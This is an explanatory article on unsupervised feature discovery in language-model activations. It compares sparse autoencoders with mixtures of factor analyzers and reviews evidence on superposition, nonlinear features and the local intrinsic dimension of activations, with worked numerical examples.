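# Finding Features in Language Models from Local Geometry, Without Labels

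## The task and its assumptions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector of a few thousand numbers, called an activation, for each token. The activation carries information about the token and its context, for example that the word is a noun, that the sentence is in French, or that the passage is about a lawsuit. These properties are called features, and one activation mixes many of them. Separating them is a central task of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers who know which feature they want can collect labelled examples and train a classifier on the activations. Without a list of the features a model represents, they have to find them from the activations alone.

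One family of methods finds features without labels by using local geometry, meaning which activations lie near one another and the few directions along which they vary there. The main method in this family is the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a probability model that covers activation space with many Gaussian clouds. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted MFA to two openly available models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which describes every activation with one dictionary of directions for the whole space. Both are featurizers, methods that rewrite an activation in terms of learned parts, but they make different assumptions about how a network stores its features.

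### Many features in one vector

The activations mostly come from the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer of a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) reads from and adds to. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. Each layer typically contributes only a small fraction of its content. These vectors have far fewer coordinates than text has properties worth tracking.

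Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, described how a network could fit the features in anyway. Suppose each feature i has its own direction vᵢ in activation space and a strength fᵢ on the current input. The activation is then the sum f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … over all features. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active at the same time. This interference is rare if features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. This arrangement, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is called superposition.

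The smallest case has two features, a and b, and one dimension. Suppose the network stores h = a − b, where neither feature is ever negative. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers a from h and b from −h, with errors only on inputs where both features are active. As the features become sparser, the share of their variance that this decoder recovers approaches 1. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that no linear readout recovers more than half of that variance. Whether a feature is recoverable therefore depends on the decoder as well as the geometry.

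Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to see whether they would arrive at this solution on their own. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features became sparse, the network represented more of them along overlapping directions. They said it was very unclear what to generalize to real models. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated features, as superposition predicts. This is commonly used as evidence for superposition, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shi and colleagues note that merely rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes also produces such neurons.

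### Directions and the sparse autoencoder

The picture of activations as sums of directions is known as the linear representation hypothesis. It contains two claims: that each feature lies along a single line in activation space, and that an activation is a sparse sum of such features. If both hold, then finding features means finding the directions, and the SAE is built to do that. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of strengths f, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation x̂:

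f = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

Here E and D are learned matrices, e and d are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of f to zero. Each column of D is one direction of the dictionary, and there are many more columns than activation space has dimensions. One such direction together with its strength is a latent, a word that Lieberum and colleagues use to keep what the SAE has learned apart from the features that the model is supposed to contain. Training minimizes

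‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where the first term measures the reconstruction error, ‖f‖₀ counts the latents that are not zero, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Versions of the SAE differ mainly in σ. A ReLU SAE zeroes the negative entries, a TopK SAE keeps only the K largest, and a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every entry below a threshold that it learns separately for each latent.

Training SAEs on a modern model takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use public ones. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, contains more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs in its main release, covering every layer of the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and one million latents and was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. Llama Scope is the corresponding suite for Llama-3.1-8B. Both suites are baselines for MFA.

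The quality of such SAEs is harder to measure than their size. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no consensus on a reliable quality metric. The survey by Shi and colleagues reports a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses an SAE's directions.

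### The days of the week

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) disputed the claim that every feature lies along a line. Its best-known counterexample is the day of the week. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two older open models, the activations for the seven days lie in calendar order around a circle. A single direction cannot represent this circle, because a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends.

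To distinguish the circle from a pair of one-dimensional features that happen to occur together, the paper calls a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active at once. Latitude and longitude together are reducible because a place can combine them freely. Dog breed, coded with one coordinate per breed, is also reducible because no dog activates two coordinates. The circle is irreducible because its coordinates are the cosine and sine of one angle, and knowing either leaves at most two possible values for the other, however one turns the axes.

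Models also use the circle. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", which the models completed correctly in 31 and 29 of 49 cases. The researchers then replaced the position on the circle with that of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents and said they did not know why they had found so few interpretable examples.

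Points between two days on the circle might also stand for something, such as the late hours of Monday. Engels and colleagues saw signs of this: the words "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, but concludes that the weekdays behave as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. It does not dispute the circle itself. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. The paper tested only one concept, whose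 values are discrete to begin with.

In another experiment, they took web-page excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the other six days. A change of context moved all seven activations by roughly the same vector. After they subtracted this common shift, the scatter around each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, and seven clean clusters appeared. This bears directly on the choice of featurizer, because the same vectors contain both clusters, which suit a description by regions, and a common shift, which looks like one term in a sum.

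### Why assumptions are unavoidable

Researchers often call the separation of features disentanglement. The word has an older meaning in representation learning, the study of how networks can learn useful codes for data, where it referred to recovering the independent factors of variation that generated a data set, such as the shape, position and colour of an object in an image. A change in one factor should then change one coordinate of the learned code. In work on language models, the network already exists, and researchers try to break its activations into parts that they can read and intervene on separately. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast and adds that researchers in both areas ask which methods and assumptions yield representations with causal effect.

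In the older field, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the task is impossible without assumptions about both the learning method and the data. For example, suppose two independent factors u and v each follow a standard normal distribution. The mixtures (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 are then also independent and standard normal, yet each changes whenever u or v does. A generator that starts from the mixtures can produce exactly the same data as one that starts from u and v, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two generators. More generally, any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density can be remixed in infinitely many ways that keep the same distribution and make every new factor depend on every old one.

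In an accompanying experiment, the authors trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They left open the possibility that the task is feasible in practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen assumption can exploit. Researchers who study a language model can also alter an activation and watch the output change, which the theorem does not take into account. But the theorem does apply to a featurizer that learns from activations alone, so the featurizer's assumptions decide which of the many possible decompositions it returns.

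*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out what this means for SAEs. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, each latent is active on a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary can. For TopK SAEs, concepts must differ in angle. They must also have equal dimension, because a TopK SAE activates the same number of latents on every input.

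The failures appeared where the analysis predicted. On artificial clusters in a plane, ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a linearly separable cluster perfectly but never exceeded an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could cut off. On clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded that cluster's dimension. The study's own design, SpaDE, measures distances to learned reference points and scored 1.0 on both clusters in the plane. That test favoured SpaDE, since the data consisted of clusters and SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts. The study also covered only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas most features of a text can occur together. These limits do not undermine its general point that every featurizer amounts to a hypothesis about how activations arise. There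 are three competing hypotheses of this kind for language models.

- An activation is a sparse sum of directions, x = Σ fᵢvᵢ, which is the hypothesis behind most SAEs.
- An activation lies in one region and has an offset from that region's centre, x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise, where μₖ is the centre of region k and the few columns of Wₖ span the variation inside it; this is the hypothesis behind MFA.
- An activation is a sparse sum of subspaces, x = Σ Vᵢfᵢ, where each fᵢ is now a short vector instead of a number; Engels and colleagues proposed this form to accommodate the weekdays, and block-sparse featurizers build on it.

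A region's centre is a point, whereas a direction has no location, and moving further along it means more of the same feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes featurizers that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. For example, under either kind of sum, the activation for the word "Monday" in a French legal text combines a weekday part, a French part and a legal part. Under the region hypothesis, the activation belongs to a neighbourhood, perhaps of weekday names or of French legal prose, and its offset from the centre has to represent everything else about it.

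### A test on known concepts

Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, Mueller and colleagues tested featurizers on concepts they had put into the text themselves. They used an artificial grammar to generate about 382,000 English sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and they varied how strongly two of these values were correlated. They used activations from Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M to compare several types of SAE with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labels.

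Most latents tracked a single concept, as one would hope, but each concept was spread over many latents. A classifier generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy levelled off. The probes identified the concepts better than any SAE until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached 0.9. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend using labels when the concept of interest is already known.

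The experiments then tested steering, which means changing an activation during a run and measuring the effect. For each concept, the latent that correlated with it best was raised, and probes on the final layer measured how far every concept moved. The selectivity score divides the target's movement by the summed movement of all values of the other concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, with weakly correlated training data, it averaged 0.25 for ReLU SAEs and 0.45 for TopK SAEs, so the combined side effects were larger than the intended effect. A few concepts scored much higher. Interactions between latents do not explain the side effects, because raising two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

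A latent can thus respond to only one concept and still affect several when someone increases its activation. This may be partly due to how the authors chose the latents, since they cite earlier work in which latents that detected a concept in the input almost never controlled it in the output. The sample is also narrow, with four categorical concepts in sentences generated from a grammar, and the authors leave it to larger benchmarks to measure how often steering fails in ordinary use.

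## Measuring whether activations are locally low-dimensional

The region hypothesis predicts that activations near a given activation vary along only a few directions, which researchers can check before they fit any model. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe this variation, and it can be far smaller than the number of entries in each activation vector. The circle formed by the weekdays, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the smallest flat subspace that contains it has two dimensions. A surface that bends more can span thousands of linear dimensions and still look flat up close.

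Shafran and colleagues base MFA on earlier reports that activations are locally low-dimensional. They treat the number of columns of Wₖ, called the region's loadings, as a conservative approximation to the region's intrinsic dimension. If the neighbours of a typical activation instead spread evenly over hundreds of directions, MFA with a few loadings per region would model most of that variation as noise.

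### Two estimators

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most, in decreasing order of variance. Applied to a single neighbourhood, it gives an estimate of the intrinsic dimension there:

1. Choose an activation and find its k nearest neighbours.
2. Subtract the neighbours' mean and compute the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along their principal directions.
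3. Take the smallest m for which λ₁ + … + λₘ reaches a chosen share of the total variance, such as 95%.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) applied this procedure, with 1,200 neighbours and a 95% threshold, to token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each vocabulary item before the first layer. Tokens with a low dimension tended to have neighbours of related meaning. Using 500 or 2,000 neighbours, or a threshold of 80% or 90%, changed the numbers but not this pattern. The estimate is therefore better for comparing places in the space than for counting directions. Small neighbourhoods also force low estimates, because k points span at most k − 1 directions after centring. A fair comparison is the same calculation on k points chosen at random.

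The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN), which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no variance threshold. It uses only r₁ and r₂, the distances from a point to its first and second neighbours. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius r grows as r to the power d. If the points have an even density out to the second neighbour, the first neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is then μ⁻ᵈ, which is also the chance that the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds μ. It follows that ln(r₂/r₁) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. Averaging the logarithm over N points and inverting gives

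d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the two neighbours are almost equally far away. This makes the logarithms small and the estimate large. The density cancels out, so one sample can contain both crowded and sparse areas.

Suppose four points have ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.4. Their logarithms are 0.182, 0.405, 0.095 and 0.336, which sum to about 1.02, so the estimated dimension d is 4/1.02, or about 3.9. Four points are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if every assumption holds exactly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 8.6, and changing the ratio of 1.5 to 3 would lower the estimate to 2.3. With 10,000 points, the 95% margin of error falls to about 2%, provided the ratios are independent. That margin covers only sampling error, and violated assumptions cause larger errors.

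### Many dimensions globally, few locally

*Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai et al., 2021) is an early source for the claim about language models. It used a related nearest-neighbour estimator and found intrinsic dimensions orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates in the vectors. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong et al., 2024) reproduced this on newer models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It used the residual stream at the last token of each sequence, at every layer, in samples of 10,000 sequences. Some samples came from The Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and others from an artificial grammar with 17-word sentences.

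TwoNN gave intrinsic dimensions on the order of 10 on both kinds of text. PCA with a 99% threshold gave linear dimensions on the order of 1,000. The linear dimension grew in proportion to the model's width, while the intrinsic dimension hardly changed. Another nearest-neighbour estimator, which Cai and colleagues had used, gave nearly identical results.

The artificial grammar also shows that the intrinsic dimension depends on the content of the text. Its sentences had 12 slots, which the researchers filled either independently or in fixed groups of four neighbouring words, leaving only three free choices. More free choices gave a higher intrinsic dimension at every layer. When the researchers shuffled the words of each sentence, the intrinsic dimension collapsed and the linear dimension rose, which suggests that the low-dimensional structure reflects meaning, not just which words occur.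 However, TwoNN's estimates did not match the number of free choices. The two versions of the grammar differ by nine choices, but the gap between their intrinsic dimensions settled at around 25 in trained models.

This evidence is necessary for MFA but not sufficient. TwoNN estimates dimension from each point's two closest neighbours, whereas one region of an MFA may hold thousands of activations. A surface that is ten-dimensional at the smaller scale can curve through many more dimensions across a whole region. TwoNN also averages over all points in a sample, so a low estimate does not rule out high-dimensional areas. Lee and colleagues used activations from the last token of short sequences, while an MFA has to describe activations from every position in a text.

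Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, studied much broader regions. They ran scientific abstracts from six fields through 11 models, from GPT-2 to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and applied PCA to all the last-token activations from each field. Often, fewer than 10% of the dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance. That is a small share of the space, but 10% of the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B is still about 410 directions. Some of the directions with less variance also distinguished condensed matter from particle physics within the physics abstracts. Using only a few loadings for a region as broad as "physics" would therefore lose information, which the region hypothesis would address by using more and narrower regions.

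Lee and colleagues call the linear dimension high and Saglam and colleagues call it low. Much of the difference may come from their thresholds of 99% and 90% of the variance, because the last few percent can be spread over a great many directions, each with little variance. Saglam and colleagues also found that the variance was most concentrated in the middle layers of the Llama models but in the early and final layers of the GPT and Gemma models, so a measurement at one layer of one model does not carry over to another.

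Even if activations were low-dimensional in every neighbourhood, the neighbourhoods might all share one small subspace rather than each needing its own directions. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) applied PCA separately within clusters of contextual embeddings and found that the clusters did not all share the same dominant directions. This result favours a model such as MFA, which learns separate loadings for each region.

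### Token embeddings do not form one smooth manifold

Papers on this subject often assume the manifold hypothesis, which says that data lie near a smooth, low-dimensional surface. Such a surface has the same dimension everywhere and looks flat near every point. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this on the input embeddings of four models. For each token, Robinson, Dey and Chiang counted the other tokens within a radius r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. The slope estimates the local dimension. On a smooth surface that does not curve too sharply, the slope should stay the same as the radius grows, so they rejected the hypothesis wherever the slope changed significantly.

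| Model | Tokens that failed the test | Median dimension at small radius | Median dimension at larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68 of 50,257 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 33 of 32,016 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 of 32,016 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 54 of 50,254 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand failed, but passing the test does not show that the surroundings of a token are smooth. The dimension also varied widely between tokens, from 9 to 220 for the middle half of Mistral's tokens at small radius. Many of the tokens that failed were fragments of words or could only begin a word, and some had several meanings. Robinson and colleagues suggest that such points may be singular, like the tip of a cone, which does not look flat at any magnification. Their test cannot distinguish a singular point from a very sharp curve. It also depends on a limit on the radius, which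 they chose by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

These results cover a fixed list of vectors, one per vocabulary item, rather than the residual stream, where the same token has a different activation in each context. The paper includes a theorem that irregularities in the token space generally persist into a model's output, given enough output tokens, but it does not measure the activations in between. Still, nobody has shown that those activations form one smooth surface, and the variation in dimension is reason enough not to assume they do.

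A local method doesn't need that assumption. It needs only a stratified space, a union of smooth pieces that may differ in dimension, such as a sheet with a wire stuck through it. Li and Sarwate (2025) proposed this description for language models in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*. They took last-layer activations for 3,000 texts from six sources, mostly reviews, tweets and news, and trained a model that divided them into five groups. PCA with a 75% variance threshold gave the groups in Llama-3.2-1B dimensions of 2, 4, 13, 16 and 16, and the groups in two other models also differed in dimension. But they fixed the number of groups in advance, so the procedure would have returned five for any data. The 75% threshold is also low. Lee and colleagues tried a measure of linear dimension that in practice corresponded to 60–80% of the variance, and it fell below the intrinsic dimension, which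 is impossible because a surface can't have more dimensions than the flat space containing it.

The stratified picture is therefore a plausible reply to Robinson and colleagues, but it is not established. It removes the problem of singular points for MFA, because separate Gaussians do not have to join smoothly. Variation in dimension is still a problem, because Shafran and colleagues gave every region the same number of loadings. In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) avoid a fixed partition by checking each piece separately. They organize training problems for a language model by splitting the problems' embeddings into smaller and smaller groups, and they stop splitting a group once TwoNN estimates a low dimension for it and its points form one connected patch.

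### How the estimates go wrong

Noise raises the estimated dimension. For example, a neighbourhood in 4,096 dimensions might have a variance of 1 along each of ten directions, plus noise with a variance of 0.01 along every direction. The noise variance adds up to about 41, four times the total for the ten real directions. With enough neighbours to measure all of this, PCA would need about 3,800 directions to reach 95% of the variance. TwoNN also overestimates the dimension when noise moves the points by more than the distance between neighbours, because at that scale the cloud extends in every direction. More data then worsens the error by bringing the neighbours closer together. Repeating the estimate on random subsets of the data, where neighbours are farther apart, is a useful check of whether it is stable.

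Too few points cause the opposite error. Neighbours are far apart, so curvature and the edges of the cloud affect the estimate, which tends to be too low in high dimensions. More data helps slowly. In ten dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about a thousand times as many points. Global measures also need a lot of data, and *IsoScore* (2021), which proposes a score for how evenly a cloud fills its space, recommends orders of magnitude more points than dimensions. Repeated text also lowers the TwoNN estimate, because two nearly identical contexts make r₁ tiny and the ratio huge. Exact duplicates make r₁ zero and the ratio undefined.

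The measured dimension can depend heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. Robinson and colleagues found that the median dimension for GPT-2 falls from 389 to 14 as the radius grows, and that the small-radius value for Llemma equals the number of coordinates in its vectors. A claim that activations have a dimension of about ten is therefore incomplete without the scale of the measurement. For MFA, the relevant scale is the size of a region.

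Massive activations can also dominate the result. These are extreme values that transformers produce in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. Early layers write these values, and later tokens attend to the tokens that carry them, largely regardless of the input. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined the middle layers of ten models. A single direction accounted for 96.9% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B and 78.1% in Gemma-2-2B, the two models to which Shafran and colleagues fitted MFA. On such a sample from Llama, PCA with a 95% threshold would return a dimension of 1, whatever the other 4,095 directions contain.

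Delisle and Tan's experiments concern SAEs. One SAE explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. They also ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five models, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another random seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the output afterwards largely solved the problem. The public SAEs used as baselines for MFA are much less affected. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the error outside the dominant direction is typically only 2–5% higher than the reported total.

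The harm to distance-based methods is an inference. Delisle and Tan call for tests of other interpretability methods but do not run them. They cite a 2021 study by Timkey and van Schijndel in which a few coordinates dominated the cosine similarity between embeddings. Euclidean distance adds up squared differences, so one coordinate that differs by 500 counts as much as 250,000 coordinates that differ by 1. If such a coordinate varies from token to token, it determines which activations are neighbours and pushes the TwoNN estimate towards 1. But if its value is nearly the same on all affected tokens, it adds little to the distances between them. Those tokens then form a distant cluster, and the distances among ordinary activations do not change. Local estimates may therefore be less distorted than global ones.

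The remedy depends on the model. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position of each text, the dominant direction's share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Before fitting an MFA, it is worth repeating the estimate without the first position, without the longest vectors, and with the dominant direction removed. If the result changes much, the original estimate mostly reflected the outliers.

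## Fitting a mixture of factor analyzers

An MFA learns where the neighbourhoods of activation space are and along which directions the activations in each one vary. An estimate of intrinsic dimension shows neither, because it is a single number for one neighbourhood. An MFA is a probability model that assigns a density to every point in activation space. Fitting it means adjusting its parameters to make the density of the observed activations as high as possible.

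### Factor analysis

The building block is factor analysis, a statistical method from 1904 that explains the correlations among many measured quantities by a few unmeasured ones. It describes a data vector x with d coordinates as

x = Wz + ε

The vector z holds R latent coordinates, where R is much smaller than d. They are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The matrix W turns them into a vector of full length, and its R columns are the loadings. The noise ε is also normal and independent in every coordinate of x, with its variances on the diagonal of a matrix Ψ. Since z and ε are independent of each other, their contributions to the covariance of x add up:

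C = WWᵀ + Ψ

Suppose x has three coordinates, the only loading vector is (2, 1, 0), and the noise variance is 1 in every coordinate. The three variances are then 5, 2 and 1. The first two coordinates have a covariance of 2, and the other covariances are zero. Ψ contributes only to the variances, so any correlation between coordinates must come from W.

PCA also finds a few directions that account for most of the variation, but it is poorly suited to mixtures. Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, point out that PCA does not define a proper density, because it fits a point equally well however far out the point lies along the principal directions. There is therefore no common scale for comparing how well different PCA models explain a given point. PCA is also sensitive to noise in single coordinates. If one coordinate varies a lot but correlates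 with nothing else, PCA makes it the first principal direction, whereas factor analysis can assign its variance to Ψ and keep the loadings for variation that several coordinates share.

### From one region to many

A single factor analyzer describes one elongated cloud. A mixture has K of them, each with its own centroid μₖ, its own loadings Wₖ and a weight πₖ, which is the share of activations that the model expects from region k. To generate an activation, the model picks region k with probability πₖ, draws z and ε, and computes

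x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The density of an activation is the weighted sum of the densities of all regions:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ), with Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

where N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) is the normal density with mean μₖ and covariance Cₖ. The sum reflects uncertainty about which region produced x. Every activation still comes from a single region, and the main objection to MFA is that activations may instead be sums of several features.

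The regions share one noise matrix Ψ. Ghahramani and Hinton note that each region could have its own, but Ψ could then no longer be interpreted as measurement noise. Sharing Ψ also prevents a common failure of Gaussian mixtures, in which a region with its own noise matrix shrinks onto a single data point and its density there grows without limit. A shared Ψ can't shrink to fit one point without worsening the fit everywhere else.

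The simpler alternative is to cluster the activations and then run PCA inside each cluster. Ghahramani and Hinton give a reason to do both at once. Different clusters can have different correlations, so each needs its own directions, but those directions also affect which points belong together. A point far from a centroid may still belong to its region if it lies in a direction along which the region is elongated.

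Mixtures of factor analyzers (MFAs) developed from mixtures of PCA models, which researchers used in the 1990s to recognize faces and handwritten characters. In 1996, Hinton, Dayan and Revow replaced PCA with factor analysis in work on handwritten digits, and Ghahramani and Hinton published an exact fitting algorithm. Richardson and Weiss fitted MFAs to large collections of images, including photographs of faces, in 2018. Shafran and colleagues believe they were the first to apply MFAs to language models.

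### What the model computes for an activation

For an activation x, a fitted MFA gives the probability that each region produced it, its position within each region, and an approximate reconstruction.

The probability that region k produced x is the region's responsibility. By Bayes' theorem, it is the region's share of the total density:

rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

The logarithm of the normal density shows what makes a responsibility large:

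ln N(x; μ, C) = −½ [ d ln 2π + ln det C + (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) ]

The last term is the squared distance from x to the centroid, measured relative to the region's spread. A displacement along a loading increases this distance much less than an equally long displacement in a direction with only noise. The determinant term penalizes wide regions, because a density that covers more space has to be lower on average.

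The latent coordinates are the expected value of z, given x and the region:

ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ)

They are also the values of z that minimize the squared reconstruction error, with each coordinate divided by its noise variance, plus the squared length of z. The extra term pulls ẑₖ towards zero, because the model expects most activations to lie near the centroid. Multiplying ẑₖ by the loadings gives the offset Wₖẑₖ. The reconstruction averages over the regions, weighted by responsibility:

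x̂ = Σₖ rₖ(x) (μₖ + Wₖẑₖ)

Shafran and colleagues write the same sum as a dictionary multiplied by a list of coefficients, which makes it comparable with an SAE. The dictionary contains every centroid and every loading, K(1 + R) vectors in all. A centroid's coefficient is its region's responsibility, and a loading's coefficient is that responsibility times the loading's latent coordinate. If one region has nearly all the responsibility, x̂ is close to that region's centroid plus the offset from it.

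That is expected in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose one region fits an activation from Llama-3.1-8B better than another by 0.01 in log density for each of the 4,096 coordinates. The total advantage is 41, which makes the better region about 6 × 10¹⁷ times as likely, given equal weights. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in activations, therefore includes a way to soften the responsibilities. It divides the logarithm of each πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ) by a temperature τ before normalizing, and a τ above 1 spreads the responsibility over more regions.

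Responsibilities always sum to 1, so an activation unlike anything in the training data is still assigned to whichever region fits it least badly. A high responsibility therefore does not show that a region fits well. Shafran and colleagues describe this as a limitation of MFA that adding regions cannot fully remove. The total density p(x) is a better warning sign, since it is low when no region fits.

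### A worked example

An example with two regions in a plane shows how these formulas work together. Region 1 has its centroid at (0, 0) and one loading, (3, 0). Region 2 has its centroid at (4, 2) and one loading, (1, 0). The noise variance is 0.25 in both coordinates, the weights are equal, and the activation is x = (4, 0).

Both loadings are horizontal, so WWᵀ adds 9 to the horizontal variance in region 1 and 1 in region 2, and nothing to the vertical variance in either. Adding the noise covariance gives each region's covariance matrix C, which is diagonal. The scaled squared distance is therefore the sum of the displacement's squared coordinates, each divided by its variance. The density is exp(−½ × scaled squared distance) / (2π√det C).

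| Quantity | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement x − μ | (4, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Ordinary distance | 4 | 2 |
| Variances (horizontal, vertical) | 9.25, 0.25 | 1.25, 0.25 |
| Scaled squared distance | 16/9.25 = 1.73 | 4/0.25 = 16 |
| Determinant of C | 2.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Density at x | 0.0441 | 0.0000955 |
| Responsibility | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The activation is half as far from the second centroid as from the first, yet region 1 is about 461 times as likely. The activation lies along region 1's loading, 1.3 standard deviations from the centroid. It is four standard deviations below region 2's centroid, in a direction where that region has only noise. Region 1's greater width lowers its likelihood by a factor of 2.7, which is far too little to change the result. K-means assigns each point to the nearest centroid, so it would have put this activation in region 2.

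In region 1, WᵀΨ⁻¹W is 9/0.25 = 36, and adding 1 gives 37. WᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ) is 3 × 4/0.25 = 48. The latent coordinate is therefore 48/37, or about 1.30, and multiplying it by the loading gives an offset of (3.89, 0). Because the centroid is at the origin, the reconstruction of x is also (3.89, 0). The remaining 0.11 of the displacement is the estimated noise. In region 2, the displacement is perpendicular to the loading, so the latent coordinate is 0 and the reconstruction is the centroid. Averaging the two reconstructions by responsibility changes the result only slightly, to (3.89, 0.004).

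If x moves straight up, the responsibilities become equal at a height of about 0.77, and above that region 2 has the larger one. The change is fairly abrupt, with region 2's responsibility already at 0.87 at (4, 1). A temperature of 4 would make the assignment much less certain, lowering region 1's responsibility for the original point from 0.998 to 0.82.

### Why single loadings have no fixed meaning

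In the example, replacing the loading (3, 0) with (−3, 0) changes nothing except the sign of the latent coordinate. With several loadings there is much more freedom. Let Q be any rotation of the R latent coordinates, so that QQᵀ = I. Then

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Replacing W with WQ, for any orthogonal matrix Q, leaves the covariance, density, responsibilities and training loss unchanged. The latent coordinates change from ẑ to Qᵀẑ, but the offset stays the same because WQQᵀẑ = Wẑ. For example, the loadings (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) describe the same region as (1.41, 0.71, 0) and (−1.41, 0.71, 0). With ten loadings, Q has 45 free angles.

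Therefore, no amount of data can distinguish one set of axes from another. The impossibility proof by Locatello and colleagues remixes two normal factors in the same way. By contrast, rotating a group of an SAE's latents generally turns zeros into nonzero strengths, which raises the sparsity penalty. An MFA has no such penalty on its latent coordinates, and their standard normal distribution is equally wide in every direction.

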